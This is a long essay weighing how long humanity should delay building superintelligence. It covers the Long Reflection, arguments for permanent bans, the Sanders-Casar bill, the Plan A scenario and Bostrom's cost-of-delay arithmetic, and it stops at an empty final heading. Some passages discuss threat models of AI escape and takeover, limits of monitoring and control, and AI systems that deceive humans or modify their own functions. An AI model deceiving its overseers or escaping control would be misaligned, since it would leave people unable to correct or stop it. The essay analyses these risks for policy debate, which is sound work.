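Even a perfectly controllable superintelligence would serve somebody's values, and those values might be badly wrong. Ord and the philosopher William MacAskill have proposed that humanity at some point stop and work out what is worth wanting before it does anything irreversible.

*What is existential security* quotes a passage from Ord's book *The Precipice* that describes three phases. Humanity would first reach existential security, where existential risk is low and stays low. It would then undertake the Long Reflection, and only afterwards set about achieving its potential. Another passage from the book, which opens *For A Deep Reflection*, describes the Long Reflection as a time to consider "what we truly desire" and which possible future would be best.

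In 2018 interviews collected in *Quotes about the long reflection*, MacAskill suggested how long such a reflection might last. One suggestion has ten billion people debating for 10,000 years, and another is a million years. MacAskill reasons that a person should spend at least a few minutes reflecting before committing to a career, and that for a civilisation that might last billions of years, tens of thousands of years are equivalent to those few minutes.

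The case for reflection begins with moral mistakes that people in the past made confidently. Aristotle thought hard about ethics and still defended slavery, and MacAskill expects later generations to find equally deep errors in today's morality. In *The Long Reflection*, Ord (2020) sees a clear decline in persecution and intolerance over the centuries, but adds that even the most progressive countries have a long way to go. He counts the treatment of billions of animals in the modern meat industry among the remaining injustices.

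Neither philosopher calls for postponing superintelligence in these texts. MacAskill places the reflection after extinction risk has fallen almost to zero, when people have "vast intelligence" compared with today. In one of the interviews, MacAskill imagines that people have already solved the problem of controlling AI and that AI systems run the economy. Those systems would help with the reflection by offering moral arguments, while people kept the decisions or handed them over gradually. On this plan, superintelligence could come before the thousands of years of philosophy.

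Ord also puts security before reflection. When asked on the podcast about slowing the growth of humanity's power, Ord called this extremely difficult in practice and said, "I don't recommend that we try." Ord thought the few people who cared about the long-term future would waste their energy arguing against technological progress, and would do better to improve humanity's wisdom. But Ord was speaking in 2020 about technology in general, and might well judge a halt to superintelligence alone differently.

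MacAskill, a moral philosopher, has since told 80,000 Hours, a career advice organisation with a podcast, that he has "no clue" what a good society of humans and trillions of AI beings would look like. But in a 2026 interview with the organisation, his response was to work on the character of AI systems, partly so that they help people reflect on their values.

### A superintelligence in 1492

A thought experiment about Spain in 1492 gives a stronger reason to do the moral work first. Aliens give Columbus the plans for a superintelligence that will be perfectly aligned with the ethical principles of whoever builds it, and he asks King Ferdinand and Queen Isabella to fund it. You are one of the monarchs, but you have your modern knowledge. You know that Spain is expelling its Jews and will persecute Muslims and Protestants, commit atrocities in the Americas, and take a large part in the slave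 trade. Almost any modern reader would refuse to fund the project. People five centuries from now might object just as strongly to a superintelligence built around the values of 2026.

The example shows that a superintelligence aligned with its builders is not necessarily good. It is a stronger argument for waiting if the first owners' values would be permanent. If later Spaniards could have corrected the machine as their morals changed, building it would have been less disastrous, though still terrible for its early victims. MacAskill warns, in a passage from *What We Owe the Future* quoted in *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, that advanced AI could let those in power lock in their values indefinitely.

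*Pausing AI Is the Best Answer to Post-Alignment Problems* (2026) uses this danger to argue for delay. An aligned superintelligence might have fixed values, in which case people would need to get their ethics right before building it. Or it might be corrigible, meaning that it does what its controllers say and lets them change its goals. A corrigible system would leave time for a long reflection, but the first people to control it could use it to take over the world. The essay concludes that humanity cannot safely postpone the reflection until after it builds superintelligence.

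One commenter objected that an intermediate design is possible, in which a superintelligence refuses to help anyone seize power but accepts changes to its values through a legitimate process that requires many parties to agree. The essay's author answered that this would still fix some values permanently, and that nobody knows how to choose them safely. That is true today. But if researchers could build such a system, humanity could launch it without first settling ethics, as long as there was a reliable way to keep ethical questions open and prevent a few people from deciding them. Finding one is a very hard engineering and political problem, but it would not obviously take a century.

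The Spanish example also gives little support for waiting a century in particular. In 1592, a century after Columbus sailed, the Inquisition was still active and the Atlantic slave trade was still growing. Cuba, then a Spanish colony, kept slavery until 1886, almost four hundred years after the voyage. A wait based on this history would have to last several centuries, and the first two or three might bring little improvement.

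### Would people be wiser by then?

Values could also get worse. A country that is fairly free today may be a dictatorship in 2126. One critic of the thousand-year pause imagined a treaty delaying superintelligence, the modern order then collapsing, and the surviving states racing to build it. In that case, it would have been better to build it while functioning governments could still supervise the work. The critic did not think this scenario likely, but it is hard to dismiss over a century.

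Supporters of a very long wait reply that societies improve over millennia, even if some centuries go badly. This reply makes the wait ten times longer based on only a few millennia of recorded history. The improvement would also be hard to recognise. People today judge 1492 by their own standards and find that morals have advanced since. The people of 2126 will probably think the same about 2026, even if their values have changed for the worse.

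Moral knowledge also doesn't reliably change what people do. *We won't solve post-alignment problems by doing research* notes that moral philosophers almost all agree that factory farming is wrong, yet it persists. Even if a century of reflection produced excellent work on ethics, the people in charge of the first superintelligence might ignore it.

Waiting might also settle some of the questions it was meant to keep open. The Effective Altruism Forum's entry *Long reflection* describes this objection and credits it to the economist Robin Hanson and to Felix Stocker, in *Reflecting on the Long Reflection* (2020). Removing almost all existential risk would probably require large, irreversible decisions about global government, space settlement and the enhancement of human minds, the same decisions people were meant to reflect on first. A century-long halt raises a smaller version of this problem.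 Governments would need institutions strong enough to stop everyone from building superintelligence for four generations. Those institutions would shape what people could do and perhaps what they thought, and would make the halt more likely to become permanent.

### The people who would not live to see it

Almost everyone alive today would die before a century's wait ended, and even a much shorter wait would mean more deaths. Barnett would accept a one-year delay that cut the risk of extinction by ten percentage points, but not a ten-year delay that cut it by one, because nearly a billion people who might otherwise have been saved would die in those ten years. That estimate seems high. Bostrom cites 170,000 deaths a day, which comes to about 620 million over a decade and more than six billion over a century.

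Miller answers that humanity can work on ageing without superintelligence. The AI industry spends hundreds of billions of dollars a year, and Miller would rather put that money directly into longevity research. Miller also doubts that a superintelligence could conquer ageing quickly, because clinical trials in humans take years however well the drug is designed. That is a good reason not to expect cures within months, but it hardly matters when the alternative is to wait a hundred years. Investors also fund AI because they expect to profit, so if governments blocked superintelligence, most of the money would go somewhere other than medicine.

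A utilitarian who takes the impersonal view can accept all this and still favour the wait, because far more people could live in the future than are alive now. Most voters probably do not think that way. One participant in the debate over the thousand-year pause expected the pause to lose any public vote, because people care far less about the happiness of distant strangers than the utilitarian argument requires. Others thought it perfectly reasonable for people to want superintelligence in their own lifetimes. A long halt would need support from several successive generations, and each could hope to see the benefits of advanced AI only by ending the halt.

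### A world that could wait that long

Waiting a century would require rival governments to cooperate through changes of leadership, economic crises and probably some wars. Governments that could do that might not need to wait so long, because they could build superintelligence slowly in a single joint project, stop whenever something went wrong, and share the results. Ord made a similar point on the Future of Life Institute's podcast. Ord did not think surviving would be very hard if humanity acted like the only player in a game, because it could be more careful as its power grew.

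This objection is strong against anyone who wants to wait a hundred years mainly because companies and countries are racing. An agreement firm enough to hold for a century would already have ended the race, and ten or twenty careful years might then achieve most of what the longer wait was meant to achieve. The objection also weakens the reply that a well-coordinated world would face little background risk while it waited. Such a world could wait fairly safely, but it would also be unusually well placed to go ahead with advanced AI.

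But coordination would not solve alignment. Two governments that trusted each other completely could still build a superintelligence that neither could control, and if alignment research needed a century, they would have to wait. They might also find it easier to agree that nobody should build one than to agree on whose values it should serve.

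## Permanent bans and opposition to AI as a whole

Some people would refuse to build superintelligence even after a century of research. They think nobody could ever control it, or that people should not live under it even if somebody could. Others object to the AI that companies already sell, mostly for reasons unrelated to superintelligence. Both groups often campaign alongside people who want a long delay, so the three are easy to confuse.

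### Could anyone control something much smarter?

Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, argued in a 2022 paper that people will not be able to control superintelligence. To control a system, they have to predict what it will do, or at least check that its plans are acceptable. They cannot do either reliably with today's models. A much more capable system would think of options its overseers had missed, and overseers who could foresee all its decisions would be as capable as the system itself.

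Yampolskiy also argues that control conflicts with good judgement. Suppose a passenger tells a self-driving car to stop. The car could brake at once in the middle of a motorway, pull over when it was safe, or guess that the passenger needed a toilet and drive to the next rest stop. It could also ignore the passenger and drive to the gym, because exercise would do them good. The passenger has less control in each successive case because the car relies more on its own judgement.

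Manuel Alfonseca and colleagues published a mathematical version of the argument in 2021. It uses Alan Turing's proof that no general method can determine, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. If a checker could always tell whether running a program would harm people, somebody could give it a program that first runs another program, P, and does something harmful once P has finished. The combined program is harmful only if P stops, so the checker could be used to determine whether any program stops. Turing proved that this is impossible, so no such checker can exist.

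The proof is sound, but it only rules out a checker that works on every possible program, so it doesn't show that verifying a particular AI system is impossible. Engineers need just one design that they can verify, and they can refuse to run anything else. Programmers have proved that some software, including a small operating-system kernel called seL4, does what its specification requires. Nobody knows how to do this for a model with billions of weights, or how to write "does not harm people" as a specification.

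The philosopher Tamlyn Hunt goes further than Yampolskiy in Scientific American's *AI Safety Research Only Enables the Dangers of Runaway Superintelligence*. Hunt argues that any safeguard will have some chance of failing and that a superintelligence would exploit the smallest gap. Hunt concludes that safety research increases the danger, because companies keep building more powerful AI, believing somebody will find a solution in time. Jan Leike, who then led safety research at OpenAI, told Hunt that nothing in the real world is perfect, and that safeguards are either good enough or not.

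Leike is right about most engineering, but people would have to control a superintelligence indefinitely. A 0.1% chance of losing control each year adds up to a 63% chance over a thousand years. If the yearly risk started at 0.1% but halved every decade, the total would never exceed about 2%. Safeguards could therefore be imperfect, but they would have to keep improving. A permanent ban has a similar weakness, since a single violation in any year could defeat it.

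Yampolskiy agrees with Hunt that safeguards cannot be perfect, but told him that research might raise the chance of controllable AI from 1% to 2%. Hunt thought an increase from one in a trillion to two in a trillion was more likely. Both estimates are guesses, and they differ by a factor of ten billion, so agreeing that safeguards cannot be perfect does not settle how hopeless the problem is.

Hunt's complaint about safety research has some basis. Training models on human feedback, a method developed partly for safety, helped turn language models into products that millions of people wanted to use. This is a reason not to rely on safety research during a race, but during a halt, companies could not use the results to justify building the next, larger system. Hunt ends by asking only for a global pause while people debate AI safety. This is puzzling, because if AI were impossible to control,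 no debate could make it safe to resume.

Someone who thinks control is probably impossible could still prefer a conditional halt to a permanent ban, because no uncontrollable system would pass a reliable test. However, experts could approve one by mistake. Suppose there is an 80% chance that control is impossible and, if it is, a 5% chance that experts would approve a system anyway. A conditional halt would then carry a 4% risk of catastrophe and offer up to a 20% chance of gaining a superintelligence that people could control. A permanent ban would eliminate both. The ban looks better to people who are more certain that control is impossible or who trust the experts less.

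### A benevolent ruler

A second argument for never building superintelligence would hold even if someone found a perfect method of alignment. The philosopher Philip Pettit holds that people are free only if nobody has the power to interfere with them at will. On this view, a slave with a kind master is unfree because the master could stop being kind. Pettit developed this idea to explain political freedom, but it also applies to a superintelligence that governed well. People might get everything they asked for and still depend on the goodwill of something they could not remove.

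People could also keep the final say over decisions but have little real control. If a superintelligence understood medicine, economics and war far better than any official, refusing its advice would usually be a mistake. Officials would approve plans they could not assess, and after a generation or two, nobody might be left who could draw up an alternative.

H.F., a contributor to the Effective Altruism Forum, once defended a much broader refusal. H.F. asked why people could not accept the human condition as it was, and imagined humans remaining the dominant intelligent species for more than 10,000 years, still dying within about a century, with no AGI, mind uploading or great extension of life. In January 2024, after discussions with other people, H.F. stopped believing that a permanent halt to technological progress was realistic and began to doubt that even a long pause was feasible,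 but did not concede that superintelligence would be good for people.

A person can object to being ruled by machines without accepting most of H.F.'s programme. For example, someone might refuse to live under a superintelligence and still want drugs that slow ageing.

Being surpassed by machines does not always make human effort pointless. A computer beat the world chess champion in 1997, and people still enjoy chess. But the argument from dignity is stronger for government and work than for games, because chess players do not lose their vote, or usually their income, when a computer plays better.

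A permanent ban also takes a decision away from people who are not yet born, which seems odd for a policy based on self-government. John Stuart Mill's discussion of slavery suggests a reply. He thought that people should not be free to sell themselves into slavery, because doing so would destroy the freedom that justified letting them choose. Building a superintelligence that nobody could ever remove from power would similarly end humanity's freedom to decide for itself. This is a good reply, but it is weaker if later generations could switch the superintelligence off.

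### Objections that a proof of safety would not answer

Opponents of present AI usually object to things that are already happening. In their 2025 book *The AI Con*, the linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna argue that companies use inflated claims about AI to replace workers with poor substitutes, exploit writers and artists, and extend surveillance. They regard warnings about extinction as part of the same hype. In December 2025 the environmental organisation Food & Water Watch led more than 230 groups in asking the US Congress for a national moratorium on new data centres, citing electricity prices, water use and emissions. The Human Artistry Campaign, a coalition of creative-industry groups, objects to companies training AI on artists' work without permission, but would accept AI trained on licensed work.

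Critics who oppose AI as a whole often object to what its owners do with it. Many of their complaints would remain even if superintelligence were proven to always do what its owners wanted. Data centres would use as much electricity as before, and artists would still not have given permission for the use of their work. Some complaints would become more serious, because alignment would make AI more useful to its owners. An employer could replace more people with a machine that never made mistakes, and a government could watch its citizens more effectively with one that never disobeyed.

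Some politicians combine these complaints with fear of catastrophe. In March 2026 Sanders introduced the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), which he had announced with Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez. According to PC Gamer, his reasons included the economy, democracy, privacy, the environment and "even our very survival as human beings". The *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act Section by Section* (2026) lists among its findings Amodei's prediction that AI could displace half of all entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years.

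| | Supporters of a long delay | Supporters of a permanent ban | Opponents of present AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| What they oppose | Building superintelligence before people are ready, and in some cases AGI | Building superintelligence at any time | Many current products, and the data centres that run them |
| Why | It might kill or disempower everyone, and society is unprepared | Nobody could control it, or people should not live under it | Lost jobs, use of creative work without consent, surveillance, energy use, treatment of people as replaceable |
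| What would change their minds | Strong evidence of safety, and for some also public consent | A convincing method of control, for those who doubt that one exists; perhaps nothing, for those who object to machine rule | Pay, consent, privacy and cleaner power; for some, nothing |
| What may continue | Most existing AI and narrow tools | Usually the same, though a few would restrict narrow AI too | Uses that meet those demands; for the strictest critics, very few |

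### The Sanders-Casar bill

A bill from Sen. Bernie Sanders and Casar would "permanently ban the development and deployment of superintelligent AI", according to *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, released by Sanders' office on 3 September 2026. The bill would also pause advanced AI temporarily, create a Department of Artificial Intelligence and commit the United States to seeking a ban everywhere else. People who broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years.

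The ban has no expiry date, and the sponsors' announcement includes no scientific test that would end it. In *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* (Marcus, 2026), the AI critic Gary Marcus complains that only an act of Congress could undo it. But Congress can repeal any law it has passed, so "permanent" here means until a later Congress repeals it. Lawmakers who want a more lasting rule have to put it in a constitution. Germany's, for example, prohibits any amendment that would affect its basic protection of human dignity.

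The sponsors narrowed their definition of superintelligence before introducing the bill. Sanders and Casar's 3 September summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defined it as AI able to "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks. That would have included AGI, and arguably some models already in use. The bill introduced on 23 September instead required a system to beat human performance in most domains or tasks, as Stan (2026) reported in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*. Under a separate test, the ban would also cover any system able to plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity.

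Another part of the bill goes much further. According to the text quoted in Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), it would ban anyone from developing, possessing, funding or deploying a system with even one of six "precursor" traits. One is the capacity to automate AI research or greatly accelerate it. In Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026), Casar highlighted others, including deceiving humans, modifying the system's own functions and helping to design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons.

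The sponsors say today's models can automate research to build smarter AI and can get around restrictions to hack into computers, which is also on the list. If they are right, the bill would outlaw some of the best models now in use. The sponsors may not intend this. Casar said the bill would not pause all AI, and he was enthusiastic about medical breakthroughs. The new department would also supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, so companies might be able to make some models legal by altering them. But a court would apply the words of the law, and Reason points out that the criminal penalties cover reckless violations as well as deliberate ones.

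The temporary pause would apply to systems trained with 10²⁵ operations or more. This threshold is about half the computation used to train GPT-4 and a hundredth of the cap Aguirre proposed. The pause would begin immediately and end when the department was fully staffed and had set clear rules. Companies would then need a charter to build or sell advanced AI, and would have to submit their plans before development and get approval before release.

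Nobody knows how long the pause would last. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a smaller agency, opened a year after Congress created it in July 2010 and did not have a Senate-confirmed director until July 2013. A similar pace would mean a pause of one to three years, far shorter than a delay of decades. A president who wanted a longer pause might leave posts empty.

The reasons that Sanders and Casar give would also support a conditional halt. Sanders wants to ban systems "that humanity cannot fully control", and Casar wants to ban those "too powerful to control". If researchers learned to control superintelligence fully, these reasons would no longer apply, but the ban would remain. In November, discussing a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement, Casar said that such self-improvement should not continue unabated "until we have better control on the situation". Someone who believed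 that control was impossible, or that people should not live under even a safe superintelligence, would have no reason to set that condition.

Marcus would accept a pause of several years but opposes the permanent ban, and instead recommends a rule proposed by Aguirre. Under that rule, developers could build more powerful general and autonomous systems once they had shown an independent authority, "with high assurance", that alignment, control and oversight were sufficient. Marcus argues that this standard gives companies a reason to do the research that they would not have under a permanent ban. This is an advantage if control is possible. But companies would also have a reason to produce a demonstration that only looked convincing, so the rule would depend heavily on the authority's independence and competence.

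### Conditions that nobody could meet

A conditional halt becomes a permanent ban if nobody can meet its conditions. The clearest example is a demand for proof that a superintelligence will never cause harm, because no complex machine could satisfy it. A numerical limit can have the same effect. Engineers need about three million trials without a failure to show by testing alone, with 95% confidence, that a system fails less than once in a million trials. If a single failure could kill everyone, they cannot responsibly run any of these trials.

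Politics can make a condition just as hard to meet. The bill text quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Bernie Sanders and AOC announce bill placing moratorium on AI data centers* would keep the moratorium in place until Congress passed AI legislation that "expressly terminates" it. Congress could pass such a law within a year or never, and companies could not speed up its passage by making their systems safer.

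Asking supporters of a conditional halt what evidence would persuade them to end it therefore distinguishes those who want a delay from those who want a permanent ban, whatever they call it. The first group can describe a result that researchers might plausibly achieve, while the second rejects every suggestion.

### Campaigning together

People with different aims can support the same bill. In *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026), Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind, endorsed the permanent ban as "a positive change for the foreseeable future", which is closer to the case for a long delay than to the case for a permanent ban. Supporters of a permanent ban and supporters of a conditional halt can work together for decades, because they disagree about little until researchers seem close to meeting the conditions.

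Alliances with opponents of present AI are likely to be less stable. Sanders and Bannon have both campaigned against data centres, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). People who fear superintelligence may join them because fewer data centres would mean less compute. But a law that lowered household electricity bills and protected local water could satisfy many residents even if the largest companies kept working towards superintelligence. Similarly, an illustrator who had lost work to a chatbot would gain nothing from an agreement that stopped superintelligence but left every chatbot running.

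Some people who worry about present harms do not want the alliance. The virologist Angela Rasmussen, whom Marcus quotes, responded to the Sanders-Casar announcement by asking for action on "the actual risks we are facing in reality" instead of bans based on hypothetical ones.

### Is a long delay a rejection in disguise?

Critics can reasonably suspect that some people ask for a long delay because it sounds more moderate than a ban. Miller invites this suspicion by doubting that alignment is solvable and being content to wait 10,000 years, which would amount to a permanent ban for anyone alive today.

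Supporters of delay can reply that people who intend to build superintelligence later would act differently in the meantime. They would fund alignment research, train people to judge it and keep a legal route to lifting the halt. Yudkowsky and Soares, who propose enhancing human researchers, fit this description fairly well. The reply is much less convincing from someone who wants to wait a century but has no research programme and cannot say what would count as success.

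A policy's name is also a poor guide to how long it would last. A new majority in Congress and a willing president could repeal the Sanders-Casar ban within a few years. MIRI's draft agreement is a conditional halt, but either the United States or China could keep it in force indefinitely by refusing to lift it.

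## The case for a shorter delay or none

Some of the most serious opponents of a long delay think superintelligence could kill everyone. They would accept a delay of a few years to about a decade, but they doubt that governments could maintain a halt for much longer or that the extra years would add much safety. Others would hardly wait at all, because about 170,000 people die every day and a superintelligence might save most of them.

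### Plan A's ten years

*AI 2040: Plan A* is a detailed proposal for waiting about a decade. The AI Futures Project, run by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, published it in July 2026 and calls it "the least bad plan we currently know of". It is a year-by-year story in which the United States makes wise decisions and all other countries pursue their own interests, cheating when that benefits them. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) summarises the plot and is by a blogger who wrote some of the scenario's text.

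In the late 2020s, alarming advances in AI convince the US president to propose joint regulation to China. China accepts, partly because it is losing the race and would prefer an enforced tie. The two governments find almost all the world's AI chips and move them to data centres that both can inspect. Companies keep training and selling models, but no model may exceed a shared capability limit, which both governments raise at the same time and by the same amount.

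In the mid-2030s they cap AI capability at about the level of top human geniuses. Billions of these systems then work on alignment and other problems. Because nobody assumes the systems are trustworthy, they stay in guarded data centres with connections so slow that copying a model out would take decades, and AI systems from other companies and countries monitor them. By about 2040, researchers are confident enough in alignment for governments to give AI control of the nuclear weapons, so that nobody can use them to start a war or stage a coup. Human leaders still make policy. Superintelligence follows soon afterwards, though Astral Codex Ten describes that timing as a plot convenience and supports waiting until 2100 if the aligned AIs advise it.

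Plan A would postpone superintelligence but not mass unemployment, so few people living through it would experience it as a delay. Rodriguez and Cox (2026), introducing an 80,000 Hours interview with Kokotajlo, note that under the plan the economy would roughly double every year and only 8% of Americans would have paid work by the mid-2030s. The rest would live on a citizens' dividend, starting at $25,000 a year in 2033.

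How much delay Plan A involves depends on when superintelligence would otherwise arrive, which is 2030 in the scenario. In Dwarkesh Patel's *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), Kokotajlo puts the chance of AI surpassing every human expert before 2029 above 50%, while Ege Erdil of Google DeepMind puts it at about 20%. Erdil's median forecast for full automation is 2040. If he is right, humanity may well get most of Plan A's extra decade without any agreement. He thinks it is too early to pause.

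### Why its authors stop at 2040

Some advocates of a shorter wait worry mainly that an agreement to wait longer would collapse. Astral Codex Ten notes that the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran barely lasted two years, and that New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear arsenals, expired in 2026. But New START is weaker evidence for a short wait than it seems, because it replaced a treaty signed in 1991, and the two countries limited their arsenals by agreement for most of three decades. An AI agreement that did as well could last until about 2060.

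Secret projects are another worry. One estimate is that inspectors would miss about 1.5% of existing chips, and that a hidden project would need more than a decade to build anything decisive with them. Meanwhile, better chips and methods would let people train dangerous models on smaller and smaller machines. According to Astral Codex Ten, the risks of nuclear war and engineered pandemics also accumulate while humanity waits, but these risks alone would still allow a delay of decades.

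Nearly all of this concerns how long a halt could last rather than how long alignment would take, on which Kokotajlo is hardly more optimistic than MIRI. He told Rodriguez that a decade would probably not be enough if only humans did the research. Ten years seems plausible only because a billion AI researchers, thinking a hundred times as fast as people, would do most of the work. MIRI regards relying on such researchers as an irresponsible gamble, and that disagreement alone could leave the two sides decades apart on how long to wait.

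The date is also less firm than the title suggests, because Plan A would let the pause continue indefinitely if alignment remained unsolved. Plan A estimates a 5% to 20% chance that governments will adopt something like it. Even if they did, Kokotajlo thinks there would be about a 15% chance of total catastrophe, which he compares to "playing Russian roulette with everyone", though he considers every alternative worse. When Axios' *First look* raised the political obstacles, Kokotajlo said it was still good to recommend what would actually be good, even if the audience probably would not listen.

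Plan A is most vulnerable in its provision for reversal, which would become harder to carry out the longer the plan worked. Plan A acknowledges that a race resumed after several years would start with ten or even a hundred times as much compute, and so would go faster than the original race. It would therefore have countries destroy the data centres built since the agreement if the agreement broke down. By the mid-2030s, however, those data centres would be producing much of America's wealth and funding the dividend on which most Americans lived. A president would have to order their destruction during a crisis with China, and trust China to do the same.

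A reader of the AI Futures Project's announcement doubted that a government that believed in superintelligence would leave it in private hands. The reader expected politicians to take over the companies, which US law arguably already allows. A takeover would not necessarily prevent a deal with China, but it would defeat the project's aim of spreading power among many companies.

### Approval at each new level

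Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, thinks it is misleading to imagine one long pause during which researchers solve alignment for good. A method that keeps one generation of AI safe might fail on the next. Carlsmith would instead have developers meet safety standards at each new level of capability before moving on. Within a country, it would be illegal for a company to proceed until a neutral third party had certified that it met the standards. Developers might wait years at some levels and only a few months at others.

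Paul Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center and recently joined OpenAI's board, gives an example of a condition that developers could meet. In Patel's *Paul Christiano* (2026), he argues that companies should pause algorithmic progress (improvements in training methods) until they can protect their models and research secrets from theft. Otherwise China could steal a superintelligence while American companies were still building it, and those companies could then no longer risk slowing down if it began to misbehave. This condition is easier to test than most, because a government can hire experts to try to break in.

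Carlsmith expects the first years of delay to be worth most because researchers would make the easiest improvements first. Launch risk is the chance that building superintelligence kills or permanently disempowers humanity. If it starts at 20% and halves every five years, the first five years of delay remove ten percentage points of risk, while years 16 to 20 remove only 1.25. But the losses from waiting stay about the same each year.

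Carlsmith estimates that each year of delay carries about a 0.75% risk of death for the average person and a 0.1% risk of an existential catastrophe from something other than AI. Roughly, another year is worth waiting if it reduces launch risk by more than that. Carlsmith thinks this would be quite easy, "maybe not for decades, but at least for years". In the example above, somebody who cared only about people alive today would wait about nine years, and somebody who cared only about humanity's long-term survival would wait about twenty-three. Carlsmith's estimates can therefore support a long delay if safety research goes reasonably well and later generations matter a great deal.

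Carlsmith's stronger doubts about waiting for decades are political. Many countries and companies could eventually build dangerous AI, a new government might abandon the agreement, and nobody knows how to verify a ban on research into better methods. Carlsmith also worries that an international body strong enough to enforce restraint would concentrate power, and that democracies might restrain themselves while authoritarian rivals caught up. Still, Carlsmith criticizes people who reject all restraint, writing that their position would amount to "our plan is to die" if humanity could survive only by slowing down.

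The standards could also be too strict. Carlsmith warns against demanding a formal proof of safety or an extremely thorough consensus, because other dangers continue during the wait. This is a fair challenge to supporters of the *Statement on Superintelligence*, which requires broad scientific agreement without specifying how broad.

Approval in stages has two weaknesses. First, Carlsmith would consider changing the standards if unapproved projects were catching up. This is sensible, since a strict standard achieves little if a reckless rival builds the AI first. But AI companies nearly always think a rival is catching up, so they could use this exception to escape almost any standard. Second, small risks add up. If regulators approved five successive levels, each with a 3% chance of catastrophe, the total risk would be about 14%, close to Kokotajlo's figure for Plan A.

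### Surgery for a fatal illness

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom argues that developing superintelligence is like having risky surgery for severe heart disease, not like playing Russian roulette. The patient might die during surgery, but will die fairly soon without it and could gain many healthy years if it succeeds. Waiting for a better surgeon may make sense, but every month of waiting brings some risk of a fatal heart attack.

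Yudkowsky and Soares say that if anyone builds superintelligence, everyone dies. Bostrom answers that one could equally say everyone dies if nobody builds it, since ageing and disease will otherwise kill everyone now alive. He supposes that a successful superintelligence would reduce death rates to those of healthy 20-year-olds, giving people a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. His simplest calculation therefore favours launching even at an almost 97% risk that everyone dies, if the only alternative is never to launch.

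That is a strong argument against a permanent ban, but supporters of delay can instead argue for launching later at a lower risk. Bostrom accepts that this can be worthwhile. He often favors an approach he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth", which means moving quickly to AGI and then pausing for months or a few years before using it fully. He thinks researchers would learn most once they had the actual system to study.

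Bostrom's surgery analogy makes humanity's situation seem more urgent than it is for most people. His patient has months to live, but he assumes that the average person has about 40 years left. A patient with 40 years left would be wise to wait if surgeons were improving quickly. Bostrom recognises that the old, the sick and the poor have more reason to want an early launch than the young and comfortable. But while a surgeon can treat one patient and let another wait, a failed superintelligence would kill both the people who wanted an early launch and those who wanted to wait.

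If future generations matter, human extinction also differs from a patient's death in surgery because it leaves no one to carry on. Bostrom deliberately sets this aside by considering only the interests of people who already exist, so the surgery comparison gives little guidance to anyone who takes the impersonal view.

### The deaths during a twenty-year delay

Bostrom's figure of 170,000 deaths a day comes to about 62 million a year, or 1.24 billion over twenty years. That is more than 15% of the eight billion people alive today. But these deaths count against delay only to the extent that superintelligence would have prevented them.

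The share of deaths a superintelligence would have to prevent to justify launching now depends on how much safer waiting would make the launch. Suppose twenty years of research would cut launch risk from 10% to 5%. If all 1.24 billion deaths in that time were among people now alive, about 6.76 billion people alive today would survive the wait. Launching now would expose them to an extra five percentage points of risk, an expected loss of about 340 million lives. Because the launch would have a 90% chance of success, a successful superintelligence would have to prevent about 375 million deaths over the twenty years, or 30% of the total, to offset that loss.

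| Launch risk now | Launch risk after twenty years | Share of the 1.24 billion deaths that superintelligence would have to prevent |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.1% | 5% |
| 5% | 1% | 23% |
| 10% | 5% | 30% |
| 10% | 1% | 54% |
| 20% | 10% | 68% |
| 50% | 25% | More than all of them |

A superintelligence could not prevent all these deaths, even if it worked perfectly. Bostrom notes that new treatments usually have to pass long clinical trials and then take more time to reach most of the world. He is discussing AI slightly below AGI, but some of the same delays would probably apply to superintelligence. If the cures took eight years to arrive and then prevented four deaths in five, superintelligence would prevent 48% of the deaths over the twenty years. Preventing that many deaths would justify launching now if waiting cut the risk from 10% to 5%, but not if waiting cut it to 1%.

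The argument from daily deaths is strongest for people who think the risk of launching superintelligence is already low, or that research would reduce it very little. If the risk is 50% and research could halve it, the argument fails even if superintelligence would end all death on its first day.

This count treats every death alike. Better medicine would mostly save old people, while a catastrophe would also kill children. Someone who counted years of life instead would therefore require superintelligence to prevent a larger share of deaths to justify the risk, unless it also cured ageing and gave old people centuries more to live.

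### Medicine without superintelligence

Yudkowsky and Soares reply that a superintelligence would save nobody if it killed everyone. If the risk is as high as they believe, waiting is worthwhile even if progress is slow. A twenty-year delay that cut the risk at launch only from 95% to 90% would double the chance of success, which would easily outweigh the loss of 15% of the people who hoped to benefit. Bostrom's argument is much stronger against someone who puts the risk at 5%.

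They add that a halt would leave other ways to save lives. Medical research and narrow AI could continue, and dying people could choose to have their brains preserved in the hope that later technology would revive them.

The first part of this argument is convincing up to a point. Kokotajlo thinks that even if AI never improved beyond today's models, its effects over twenty years would be as large as those of the internet. But Carlsmith suspects that relying on safer, narrower tools would mean giving up more than their advocates hope. Better tools can help design a drug but may do much less to explain why people age.

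Brain preservation is unlikely to work. Nobody has ever revived a preserved human brain, and only a few hundred people have undergone the procedure. To offset the deaths during a delay, it would have to work and reach most of the 170,000 people who die each day, many of them in countries without adequate hospitals. It might be a reasonable gamble for someone who is dying anyway, but governments should not treat it as a substitute for a cure.

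Better medicine could make a long delay much easier to justify. Bostrom describes a case in which people become confident that age-related decline will fall by 90% within five years, without AGI. It might then make sense to launch AGI in fifty years, because most people could expect to live that long. Their risk of dying during the wait would be no higher than it would be today during a wait of less than ten years. This strengthens Miller's case for spending heavily on longevity research, especially for supporters of a long delay who care about people now alive, because success would remove the strongest objection to waiting.

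### Could a pause become permanent?

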